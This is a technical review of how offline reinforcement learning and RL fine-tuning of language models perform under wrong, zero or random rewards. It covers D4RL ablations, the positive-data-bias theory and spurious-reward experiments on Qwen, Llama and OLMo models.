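| Algorithm and recordings | True, full data | True, falls deleted | Zero, falls deleted | Deletion effect | Label effect |
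|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, hopper random | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | +13.2 | +3.8 |
| ATAC, hopper medium | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | +3.3 | +5.9 |
| ATAC, hopper medium-replay | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | −2.1 | −33.7 |
| ATAC, walker2d medium-replay | 85.7 | 80.2 | 67.2 | −5.5 | −13.0 |
| IQL, hopper medium-replay | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | −54.9 | +10.4 |
| IQL, walker2d medium | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | −39.1 | +23.5 |
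| CQL, hopper medium | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | −38.7 | +8.7 |
| CQL, hopper medium-replay | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | −75.3 | −2.5 |
| CQL, walker2d medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | −79.3 | −0.1 |

On the random hopper recordings, most of ATAC's apparent gain from zero rewards comes from the deletion, and the rest is within the variation between seeds. On the medium recordings, training with zero rewards still scores higher than training with the true reward on matched data, but by about 6 points instead of 9. ATAC's large losses on the medium-replay recordings are mostly caused by the reward labels.

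For IQL and CQL the correction changes the conclusion. CQL failed even with the true labels once the falls were removed, so the gap between its scores of 79.7 and 1.9 doesn't show that it depends heavily on its reward labels. Li and colleagues report in their main results that CQL almost completely fails on walker2d with wrong rewards. It also fails on walker2d with the true reward if the falls are missing, except on the expert recordings, where it succeeds with any reward. IQL did better with zero rewards than with the true reward on both matched datasets in the table.

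The cause of these collapses is uncertain. Algorithms such as CQL estimate the value of each situation from their own estimate for the next one, and an end-of-episode record gives them a known value to use instead. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes unstable without these records. That can't be the whole explanation, because CQL trains well on the half-cheetah recordings, which never had end-of-episode records. The collapses may also occur because the missing records held the only direct evidence that leaning too far ends the episode. ATAC and PSPI may do better because their stronger pessimism already makes them avoid whatever the recordings leave out.

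CQL's results with negated rewards are also hard to explain by the information rewards give about the task. On the medium hopper recordings with falls deleted, CQL scored 89.0 with negated rewards and 46.3 with the true ones.

A full separation needs one more condition, zero rewards with the falls left in. Shin, Dragan and Brown nearly tested this condition with CQL, since they describe changing only the rewards. On the medium hopper recordings, their CQL agents returned 2098.7 with zero rewards and 1709.9 with the true reward, so zeros did no harm. On the medium-replay recordings, they returned 563.7 with zeros, 1970.3 with a constant reward, which favours long episodes, and 2484.2 with the true reward. CQL therefore seems to need some reward signal on the more varied recordings, though a crude one achieves most of the return. The experiment used three seeds and a different implementation,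 so it is a rough check and can't replace the missing runs.

The most reliable results are those for ATAC and PSPI, which mostly lost little from the deletion, and those for the half-cheetah, where nothing was deleted. They show that training on wrong rewards can beat copying by a wide margin on some recordings and fail badly on others. The evidence that IQL and CQL are sensitive to wrong rewards on the hopper and walker2d is much weaker than the uncorrected scores suggest.

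### Whether the finding has held

Both research groups' results support the central point that a high D4RL score need not depend on the reward labels. CQL is the only algorithm both groups tested, so its results can be compared directly. On the half-cheetah, both found that CQL did badly with zeros on the random recordings and better with zeros than with the true reward on the medium-expert ones. Their results differ on the medium and expert hopper recordings, where CQL did better with zeros in one experiment and worse in the other. The deletion of falls could explain this difference. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, CQL scored 0.7 with zeros on the expert hopper recordings and 0.6 with the true reward on the same shortened data.

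Later work has relied on the finding more than it has retested it. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2024, notes that most papers on learning from preferences offline still validated their methods on D4RL. It introduces new datasets recorded to avoid the problem. On these datasets, existing methods could not properly learn many of the tasks even with many preference labels, and the paper's own method outperformed them on most tasks. This suggests that scores on these datasets depend on how good the learned reward is, although a low score can also mean that a task is hard. Both this paper and the experiment with negated rewards used Meta-World, but with different recordings, so the simulator alone does not determine whether a dataset will reveal a bad reward.

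The finding may not extend to model-based algorithms, which learn to predict the environment before choosing actions, or to recordings made up of camera images, because Li and colleagues tested neither. It also may not hold for a newer benchmark, because the outcome changed so much between different recordings of the same robot. Its designers would have to run the ablation on their own data, and they could avoid the confound by handling end-of-episode records the same way in every condition.

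## Why training on a wrong reward can still work, and how to measure the bias in the data

Li and colleagues explain their results with a five-by-five grid world in which an agent has to reach a key without touching lava. The grid is small enough that a reader can work out by hand why a pessimistic algorithm reaches the key whatever the rewards are, and much of the same reasoning applies to the hopper.

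### The key and the lava

The agent starts in the top-right corner and has 20 steps. On each step it moves forward, turns left or turns right. The true reward is +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. After reaching the key, the agent can stay there without penalty. The best possible return is 0.92, which the agent gets by taking eight actions at −0.01 each and then reaching the key.

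The dataset contains 500 recordings: 100 copies of the best route and 400 copies of a route into the lava. Li and colleagues cut each failed recording short when the agent touched the lava. The successful recordings continue to the twentieth step, with the agent sitting at the key.

Behaviour cloning copies the most common action in each situation, regardless of where that action leads or whether the recording continues afterwards. Where the two routes split, the agent heads for the lava in four-fifths of the recordings, so the clone does too and gets a return of −1.19.

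PEVI, the pessimistic planning algorithm, works backwards from the last step. It values each action at its recorded reward plus the value of the situation that follows. If the recordings don't contain that situation at that step, PEVI gives it a floor value, which is lower than any return still possible. The recordings contain nothing after the lava, so the floor value lowers PEVI's estimate for the lava route but not for the route to the key.

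Suppose the agent touches the lava on its fifth action. Leaving out PEVI's penalty for rarely recorded actions, the two routes have these values:

| Rewards in the data | Floor after the lava | Route into the lava | Route to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −16 | −17.04 | 0.92 |
| Zero | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Random, 0 to 1 (average 0.5) | −1 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Negated | −2 | −0.96 | −0.92 |

The route to the key has the higher value in every row, but only slightly with negated rewards, which are +1 for the lava and −1 for the key. Restoring the penalty for rare actions widens the margin, because Li and colleagues lower the floor whenever they raise the penalty. A coefficient of 0.1 lowers the floor by 1.5 and the value of the key route by at most 0.2. On its own, the penalty would favour the lava, since the action leading there occurs four times as often as the alternative. PEVI therefore chooses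 the key because of the floor. In the experiment, PEVI earned the optimal 0.92 with all four kinds of reward.

Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct, because pessimism gives an algorithm an incentive to stay within the data support over the long run. The clone takes only actions that appear in the data, but those actions lead it to states the data doesn't cover, and avoiding those states requires planning ahead.

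### From pessimism to a constraint

Formally, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

maximise the expected return under the given rewards, subject to never taking an action outside the data support

This constraint follows from how pessimistic algorithms treat missing data, without anyone programming it in. The recordings don't show what an uncovered action would earn, so many reward functions are consistent with them. These functions all give the same rewards for the recorded actions, but can give any value from −R to 1 for the others. Li and colleagues call an algorithm R-admissible if, given enough data, the policy it learns does nearly as well under every one of these reward functions as any policy that the data covers. A larger R means more pessimism.

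One of these functions equals the given reward on covered actions and subtracts a large penalty for every uncovered one. A policy can only do well under it by rarely taking uncovered actions. In an episode of H steps with rewards between −1 and 1, taking uncovered actions can gain at most 2H, so a penalty of 2H + 1 always outweighs the gain. For the 20-step grid world, the penalty is 41.

Li and colleagues show that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms are admissible, including model-based ones that they didn't test. They don't show this for CQL or IQL, so the theory does not directly cover two of the four value-based algorithms in their experiments.

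### Positive data bias and the main theorem

Staying within the data is only useful if the policies that do so are good at the true task. The definition of positive data bias measures this by the worst case. Take a class of possible wrong rewards. For each one, consider the policies that nearly solve the constrained problem, and measure how far their true return falls short of the best possible. The dataset is 1/ε-positively biased for that class if

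best true return − true return of the policy ≤ ε + O(δ)

for all of those policies and all of those rewards. Here δ is the amount by which a policy may miss the constrained optimum or violate the constraint, and O(δ) is an allowance proportional to it. A smaller ε means a stronger bias, and ε = 0 makes it infinite.

If every training reward is zero, for example, all policies that stay within the data solve the constrained problem equally well, so ε must be at least as large as the worst one's shortfall from optimal under the true reward. In the grid world, the only way to stay within the data for all 20 steps is to go to the key, so all such policies are optimal.

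The main theorem combines the two parts. It assumes coverage, meaning that every situation and action the optimal policy encounters has a positive probability in the data. If the data also has a 1/ε-positive bias and the algorithm is pessimistic enough, then with high probability

best true return − true return of the learned policy ≤ ε + O(ι)

for any reward in the class, where ι shrinks towards zero as pessimism and the amount of data increase. The theorem also bounds the chance of leaving the data, which leads to a separate corollary on safety.

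Coverage can hold even if the recordings are bad on average. In the grid world, four-fifths of them are failures, but the other 100 follow the best route. Without those, PEVI would have no evidence that the key was reachable. The assumption is less certain for the medium hopper recordings, since a partly trained policy may never have produced the best way of hopping.

Li and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning "doubly robust" because either a correct reward or a positive bias is enough. They borrow the term from methods for estimating a policy's value from recorded data. Their analysis also covers slightly wrong rewards. If the given reward is off by at most e per step on the recorded actions, ε is at most 2e / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount. With a discount of 0.99 and true rewards between 0 and 1, returns can't exceed 100, and an error of 0.01 per step allows a shortfall of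 about 2. Errors on actions outside the data don't affect ε, because the constraint already discourages those actions.

### Where the bias comes from

Expert recordings are the simplest source of positive bias. If the optimal policy produced all the data, following it is the only way to stay within the data, and the bias is infinite for any bounded reward. A slightly worse expert gives a slightly weaker bias, provided it always takes the same action in the same situation. An expert that occasionally takes a terrible action at random may produce data with no positive bias, because the constraint to stay within the data allows rare actions as well as common ones. Copying the expert would still work well, since the bad actions are rare.

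Early stopping can create a positive bias in data from poor policies. Suppose engineers stop recording whenever the true reward drops more than 0.05 below its maximum. Every action the data covers then earns within 0.05 of the maximum, so with a discount of 0.99, a policy that stays within the data can fall at most 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 short of the best return. Human intervention has a similar effect if the operator takes over before any action that would make the best achievable outcome much worse. The operator must judge consequences well, because a harmless-looking action can make a later accident unavoidable.

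Time limits help only if they make failed recordings shorter than successful ones. If an agent wanders the grid until the twentieth step, its recording is as long as one that ends at the key, and the floor can't separate them. Li and colleagues therefore also cut off any grid recording that had not reached the key after 19 steps. Equivalently, they suggest extending the task by one step and letting only successful recordings continue into it. The end-of-episode flag they added to Meta-World served the same purpose by treating an agent that reached the goal as staying there for ever.

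### Why varied data can weaken the effect

The grid dataset could also include recordings in which the agent turns on the spot for all 20 steps. With the true rewards, this changes nothing important, because turning returns −0.20 and the key returns 0.92. With zero rewards, both return 0, so nothing leads PEVI to choose the key over turning. With negated rewards, turning returns +0.20 and the key returns −0.92, so PEVI turns on the spot.

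Once the data covers the optimal policy, adding recordings can't improve the worst surviving policy and may introduce a worse one. The same recordings may still help a learner that has the true reward by giving it better behaviour to choose from. Li and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the usual advice to make offline data as exploratory as possible. That advice depends on having a reward good enough for the learner to tell useful behaviour from the rest.

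### When episode length predicts return

Li and colleagues plotted each D4RL recording's score against its length. On most hopper and walker2d datasets, longer recordings scored higher, and on the medium hopper dataset the score was almost proportional to length. The relationship was weaker on the medium-replay datasets. All half-cheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so their scores cannot vary with length.

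If score is proportional to length, we can roughly predict the score of an agent that survives all 1,000 steps by dividing the recordings' average score by their average length and multiplying by 1,000. The table compares this prediction with ATAC's results when every reward was zero.

| Recordings | Average length | Average score | Predicted score at 1,000 steps | ATAC's average length, zero rewards | ATAC's score, zero rewards |
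|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 457 | 44.3 | 97 | 1,000 | 94.0 |
| Walker2d, medium | 840 | 62.0 | 74 | 1,000 | 76.6 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 1,000 | 40.7 | 41 | 1,000 | 43.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 197 | 15.0 | 76 | 905 | 65.7 |
| Hopper, random | 22 | 1.2 | 54 | 714 | 22.6 |

On the three medium datasets, the prediction is within about 3 points of ATAC's score. This fits well with the explanation that the agent moved much as the recorded policy did but fell less often on the hopper and walker2d. The explanation also accounts for the difference between the hopper and the half-cheetah. The recorded hopper usually fell before the halfway point, so surviving longer could by itself double its score, while the half-cheetah had no extra steps to gain.

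The calculation fails on the random hopper recordings because they average only 22 steps, too few to show how a hopper that stays up will move. On the medium-replay recordings, survival does not determine the score. PSPI kept the hopper up for all 1,000 steps with both the true and the negated rewards, but scored 101.4 with the true rewards and 31.0 with the negated ones. The data evidently allows several ways of staying upright, including some in which the hopper makes little progress.

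These hopper and walker2d results are for the datasets with the records of falls removed. The theory treats an end-of-episode flag as a state where the agent can stay forever, so the bias could disappear if the falls were included.

### Putting a number on the bias

To estimate the bias of a real dataset, Li and colleagues train an algorithm on zero, random and negated rewards and take the lowest true return of the three:

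estimated bias = optimal return / (optimal return − lowest wrong-reward return)

If the lowest return reaches the optimum, the denominator is set to zero and the estimated bias is infinite. The estimate is 1 if the worst agent scores zero.

The optimal return is itself an estimate. In Li and colleagues' chart of ATAC's results, only the expert hopper and expert walker2d datasets have infinite bias. Given ATAC's scores, this implies that the optimal return is above 92.4 and no higher than 107.1 on the normalised scale. A value of 100, the score of D4RL's expert reference policy, fits this range. On the medium hopper dataset, ATAC's lowest wrong-reward score was 91.5, so the estimated bias is 100 / (100 − 91.5), or about 12. On the medium-replay dataset, the lowest score was 48.1, so the estimated bias is 100 / (100 − 48.1), or about 1.9.

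The estimate depends heavily on which algorithm produced the scores.

| Algorithm | Hopper medium, lowest score | Estimated bias | Hopper medium-replay, lowest score | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 91.5 | 11.8 | 48.1 | 1.9 |
| PSPI | 88.4 | 8.6 | 31.0 | 1.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 62.6 | 2.7 | 60.7 | 2.5 |
| IQL | 53.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| CQL | 36.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Measured with ATAC, the medium dataset is far more biased than the medium-replay one, but the Decision Transformer gives nearly the same estimate for both. CQL's low estimates are weak evidence about the data, because CQL did badly on both datasets even with the true rewards once the falls were missing. A low estimate could come from a dataset without positive bias or from an algorithm that failed to train.

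Near the optimum, small differences in score produce large differences in the estimate. A lowest score of 98 gives an estimate of 50, 99 gives 100, and 100 gives infinity. The estimate also depends on which score is treated as optimal. The best hopper agents score about 111, and using that value instead of 100 lowers the medium dataset's estimate from 12 to 5.7, but the medium-replay estimate only from 1.9 to 1.8. Reporting the shortfalls from 100, which are 8.5 points for medium and 51.9 for medium-replay, would convey the same information without exaggerating small differences near the optimum.

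The estimate is also probably too generous. The definition is based on the worst reward in a whole class, but the estimate uses only three rewards. A reward designed to make the hopper stand still, for example, might produce a lower score than any of those three.

Finally, the formula needs the true reward, both to score the agents and to set the optimum. Benchmark designers have that reward and can use the estimate to compare datasets, but someone hoping to train without a reward can't use the estimate to find out whether their data is biased enough. Li and colleagues leave measuring the bias without running offline reinforcement learning to future work.

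### When zeros are an acceptable label

A common practical case lies between having the true rewards and having none: a small labelled dataset and a much larger unlabelled one. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried giving every unlabelled action a reward of zero, after shifting the scale so that zero was the task's lowest reward. They prove a guarantee of the form

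return of the learned policy ≥ return of the combined data's behaviour policy − reward bias − sampling error + policy improvement

Reward bias is the error caused by the false zeros, and sampling error comes from having too little data. Policy improvement is the algorithm's gain over the recorded behaviour. Adding zero-labelled data tends to reduce sampling error but may increase reward bias, so the method helps when the reduction outweighs the increase.

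Yu and colleagues identify three favourable cases. In the first, the labelled data is a representative sample of the whole. If 1% of the records for every action have labels, each action's average reward falls to 1% of its true value, and the ranking of actions stays the same. In the second, the labelled and unlabelled data differ in quality. A reward of zero is nearly correct for poor unlabelled data, while good unlabelled data improves the behaviour that the algorithm starts from. The third is a long task with much unlabelled data. The bound on sampling error grows with the square of 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, while the reward bias grows only in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, those factors are 10,000 and 100.

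They tested the method on the hopper with 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. They also trained on the same combined data with its true rewards, so the experiment is a partial ablation of the reward labels.

| Labelled data | Added data | Labelled data only | Added data labelled zero | Added data with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
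| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

Adding zero-labelled data raised the score in five of the seven rows and lowered it in the other two. Adding medium data to expert data lowered the score by about 12 points even with the true rewards, so the zero labels did not cause that loss. Adding random data to medium data raised the score by 10 points with the true rewards but lowered it by 19 with zeros, so the labels did cause that loss.

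When the added data came from an expert, the zeros lowered the score by at most 7 points. This agrees with the theory of positive data bias, since the rewards matter less when most of the data shows good behaviour. But the agents always had some true rewards, so the experiment doesn't test learning without any. Yu and colleagues reduced the damage by keeping only the unlabelled actions that the algorithm gave a high enough conservative value. This raised the score for medium plus random data from 9.9 to 33.2, and for expert plus medium data from 64.8 to 78.1.

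Simple labels had done worse in an earlier study. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) gave every step of an expert demonstration a reward of 1 and every step of the unlabelled recordings 0. On a simulated block-sliding task with a robot arm, these labels led to a return of 58, compared with 181 for cloning the demonstrations and 214 for a learned reward. The simple labels did worse than cloning on two of the four robot-arm tasks.

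Part of the reason may be how they divided the data. Each successful recording had a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration, so about fifteen successes received zeros for every one that received ones. The label therefore reflected whether an episode was chosen as a demonstration more than whether it succeeded. Yu and colleagues kept the task's true rewards on their labelled data and found that zeros on the unlabelled data usually worked better than a learned reward. A label of zero can only be too low, but they argue that a learned reward can be too high in places and that the policy will then learn to exploit those errors. The two studies also used different algorithms, and the robot arm learned from camera images, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

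### What the theory leaves out

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the difficulty of finding a policy that survives. PEVI can calculate one for a small grid, but training a neural network to control a hopper may never produce one. That may be why PSPI, trained with random rewards on the medium-expert hopper recordings, did much worse with new seeds than with the tuning seeds. The data and settings were the same, so the bias in the data can't explain the difference.

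The proofs of admissibility assume a finite number of situations and actions, whereas the simulated robots have continuous ones. With continuous actions, no recording contains exactly the action a policy takes, so what counts as inside the data depends on how the network generalises from nearby examples. The theory also gives a reason to increase pessimism but no practical rule for choosing a setting that is "sufficiently pessimistic". In the bound for ATAC, doubling the range of values the algorithm must guard against doubles the error, and it takes eight times as much data to bring the error back down.

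Some results need another explanation. On the medium-expert half-cheetah recordings, CQL with zero rewards beat behaviour cloning by about 13 points, although neither the zeros nor the episode lengths favour the expert's half of the data. The Decision Transformer does not use pessimism, yet with zero rewards on the medium hopper recordings it kept the hopper up for 641 steps on average, compared with 540 for behaviour cloning and 457 in the recordings.

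## Running the test on language models

An agent trained on recorded data can do well despite a wrong reward because the recordings favour good behaviour. During reinforcement learning, a language model generates its own training answers, so any such bias has to come from habits it acquired before that stage. Shao and colleagues started their ablation with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model its developers had specialised for mathematics. Much of the open research on RLVR relied on this model, and some of it used no other.

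### Five rewards for one model

Each GRPO training step used 64 questions from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. Over 300 steps, it wrote about 307,000 answers. The researchers left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model because it would have complicated the analysis.

The researchers compared a reward for correct answers with four replacements. The majority-vote reward was given for matching the most common of 64 answers the model had produced before training, whether or not that answer was right. Another was given for using the right format, a third was assigned by coin toss, and the fourth was given for matching a majority answer that was wrong. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

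| Reward | Score after 150 steps | Score after 300 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.2% | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | 73.6% | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 65.0% | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 |

The correct reward scored 7.7 points higher than the coin toss, so about three-quarters of the gain was possible without correct labels. The gap depends on when training stops. At step 150 the format reward scored higher than the coin toss, but it then lost about 8 points while the coin toss gained 6.

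The incorrect labels may still contain useful information. Shao and colleagues point out that many of them are close to the true answer, so the model can earn the reward with mostly sound reasoning. Some of the labels may even be correct. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study that built labels from a model's apparently wrong answers and found that 16.4% were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the automatic check had failed. In that study, training entirely on such labels led to a MATH-500 score 9 points lower than training on correct labels, compared with 5 points lower here.

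### Newer questions

The researchers also tested the model on AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, and averaged its score over eight attempts. On the 2024 questions, correct rewards raised the score by 15.3 points, format rewards by 10.3, and incorrect and random rewards by 10.2 each. The 2025 questions were written after the training data of every model in the experiment had been collected. On these, correct rewards raised the score clearly more than the other rewards, which changed it by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

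The two years' exams have the same format, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain why the wrong rewards did so much worse on the newer one. Some of the 2024 questions may have been in the model's pretraining data. But a year of AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so part of the difference could be noise. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which wrong rewards could also improve performance without contamination.

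### What the training amplified

Before any reinforcement learning, 65% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained Python code, although it could not run code. It wrote a program and then predicted its output. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it gave the program's output as 10.816653826391969 and then answered 3√13. The answer is right, and the predicted output is correct to 14 decimal places.

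Shao and colleagues call this habit code reasoning. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. One table in the first version of the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.

Training on wrong rewards eventually raised the habit's frequency to over 90% of answers. With most of these rewards, it reached about 90% within 15 steps. With rewards assigned by coin toss, it rose more slowly, to as much as 95.6%. Correct rewards also raised it at first, but it fell again as the model became better at reasoning in words.

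The researchers sorted the 500 test questions by whether the model used code before training and after 150 steps. They reported how many additional correct answers came from each group, as counts and percentages.

| Reward | Answers with code at step 150 | Additional correct answers | Switched from words to code | Words both times | Switched from code to words | Code both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
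| Correct answer | 47% | 144 | 36 | 62 | 32 | 14 |
| Majority vote | 72% | 135 | 68 | 29 | 14 | 24 |
| Incorrect answer | 86% | 121 | 71 | 18 | 4 | 28 |
| Format | 93% | 110 | 83 | 8 | −2 | 21 |
| Coin toss | 82% | 78 | 64 | 16 | 7 | −9 |

When coin tosses decided the rewards, 64 of the 78 additional correct answers came from questions on which the model switched from words to code. With correct rewards, only 36 of 144 did, and 94 came from questions that the model answered in words after training. Random rewards also made the model slightly worse at the questions it had been answering in code all along. They seem to have made it use code more often without making its code reasoning more reliable.

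In the first version of the paper, the researchers left the exact mechanism behind the effect of random rewards to future work. In the revised version of February 2026, they attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping and conclude that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Making the habit more or less common

A model might use code mainly on questions suited to code, so the higher accuracy of those answers does not by itself show that code helps. Shao and colleagues therefore changed how often the models used code. They first did this without any training, by making each model begin its answer with a sentence proposing to solve the problem in Python.

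| Model | Answers with code before | Right with code / without | MATH-500, usual prompt | MATH-500, Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% / 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% / 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% / 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | – | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 15.2% |
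| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% / 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |

The Python opening helped the two models whose code answers were more accurate than their other answers, and hurt the two whose code answers were less accurate. Qwen2.5-1.5B is an exception because it gained 10 points despite never writing code by itself, but its starting score of 3.0% was so low that any change of prompt might have helped. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 15-point gain is weak evidence on its own, because the irrelevant prompt in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* helped the same model more.

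In the next experiment, the researchers trained the models and rewarded any answer containing the word "python" and nothing else. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved by at least as much as they had with the Python opening, while the other models improved little. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the same kind of reward did harm. A faulty check accepted wrong answers if they contained "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with a sound check.

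They also tried to suppress the habit of reasoning in code by giving a wrong reward only when the answer contained no Python. Under this rule, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so code reasoning probably accounts for most of that reward's effect. The incorrect-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller one on AIME and AMC, another set of competition problems. Something besides code must have contributed to those gains, and the researchers suggest that the model also learned to repeat itself less. Correct rewards also kept working when combined with the no-Python rule.

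Suppressing code had the opposite effect on OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo that its developers had fine-tuned on example answers. The format and incorrect-answer rewards lowered its score when used alone, but with Python banned, it gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the incorrect-answer reward. The ban discouraged the model from writing Python, a habit that went with wrong answers in this model. A wrong reward can therefore help or hurt depending on which habits it happens to favour, and testing only one or two such rewards may give a misleading impression of how a model responds.

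### Other model families

Shao and colleagues tested the same five rewards on nine more models: the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four Llama 3 models and two OLMo2 models. Every reward except the coin toss clearly improved both general-purpose Qwen models. The coin toss improved the smaller mathematics model, but only after 100 steps and by just 4.9 points on AMC. The coin-toss result is therefore strongest for the model the researchers started with.

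Outside the Qwen family, wrong rewards usually left the score flat or lowered it. The two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with rewards that carried some information about the right answer. For these models, the gap between correct and wrong rewards was at least as large as the whole gain from correct rewards, as one would expect if the labels caused the gain.

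The majority-vote reward is harder to compare between model families because the model being trained supplies the votes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right about half the time on MATH-500 before training, so many of its majority answers were probably correct. OLMo2-7B was right 9% of the time, so its votes would have been much less reliable. Worse labels, as well as different habits, could explain why OLMo2-7B didn't benefit from this reward.

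The researchers also tested models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. These models improved very little with nearly any reward, so a small gap between correct and wrong rewards would mean little for them.

### Two methods that had worked on Qwen

The comparison between model families also cast doubt on two other training methods. One-example training uses a single question with a correct answer. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 26.0 points, only 3 fewer than training on the full set of questions. Test-time training uses the test questions and labels each with the model's own majority answer, which is updated as the model learns. Shao and colleagues ran both methods on all ten models. Both worked well on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve the others.

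These replications may understate what the methods can do. The researchers used the same single question for every model, although the inventors of one-example training had warned that different models may need different questions. They also left out a term that the inventors had used to keep answers varied. On Qwen2.5-7B, their version reached 54.8%, whereas the inventors' own trained model scored 71.2% when the researchers tested it. For test-time training, they kept the original settings rather than tuning them for each model. The results therefore show that success on Qwen does not automatically carry over to other models, but they don't rule out the methods working on those models.

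The ICML 2026 version of the paper recommends testing new methods on several model families and including wrong rewards as a standard control. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with coin-toss rewards would have produced 21.4 of the 26.0 points gained from one-example training.

### Changing the practice questions

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect of random rewards depends on the training data. The researchers gave each answer a random reward between 0 and 1. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics questions from DeepScaleR and another on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Training on the mathematics questions raised the scores on MATH and AMC, as in the earlier experiment. Training on the WildChat prompts hardly changed the MATH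 score and lowered the AMC score.

They explain the difference through entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On mathematics questions entropy stayed low, so the model kept producing answers that were already likely. On conversations entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high.

This comparison changed both the subject and the number of prompts. The earlier experiment helps separate their effects because Shao and colleagues drew 19,200 times from a much larger set of mathematics questions, and the score still rose. For this model, the subject of the questions probably matters more than their number.

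Clay and colleagues also trained OLMo 3, a newer model without Qwen's strong bias towards mathematics. They started with the version fine-tuned on example answers and tested it on GSM8K (school-level word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and IFEval (following instructions). When they trained it with random rewards on 10,000 prompts, split evenly between mathematics, instructions and code, all three scores collapsed at around step 400. When they trained it on 100 mathematics questions, the damage was mostly to mathematics. By step 400, GSM8K had fallen from 86% to about 32%, MMLU from about 65% to 62%, and IFEval from about 79% to 77%.

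According to Clay and colleagues, random rewards on a narrow set of questions make a model more certain of whatever it was already likely to answer. This helps if those answers are accurate and hurts otherwise. But OLMo 3 answered 86% of GSM8K correctly before its score collapsed, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 from 49.4%. Starting accuracy on the benchmark therefore can't decide the outcome. A more specific habit may matter, as code reasoning did for Qwen, or OLMo 3 may have stopped presenting its answers in a form the marking program could read. Marking the same answers leniently would test the second possibility.

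The collapse also shows why an ablation needs the starting model's score. If training with correct rewards had left OLMo 3's GSM8K score unchanged at 86%, it would still have been 54 points higher than the score with random rewards. Someone who saw only those two results might conclude that the correct rewards had taught the model a great deal, when the whole gap existed because the random rewards had damaged it.

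### When the correct reward never pays

A correct reward can also have no effect if the model never produces an answer that earns it. Clay and colleagues showed this by training models to produce one film quotation. The reward was all-or-nothing, apart from a deduction for extra text.

| Model | Produced the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
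| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation, so every answer earned zero and the model learned nothing from the reward. Replacing this reward with zeros would not change the score, even though the reward expresses the task exactly. A small gap in an ablation can therefore mean that the model never earned a reward and so learned nothing from the labels. Recording how often the correct reward is nonzero during training would show whether this happened.

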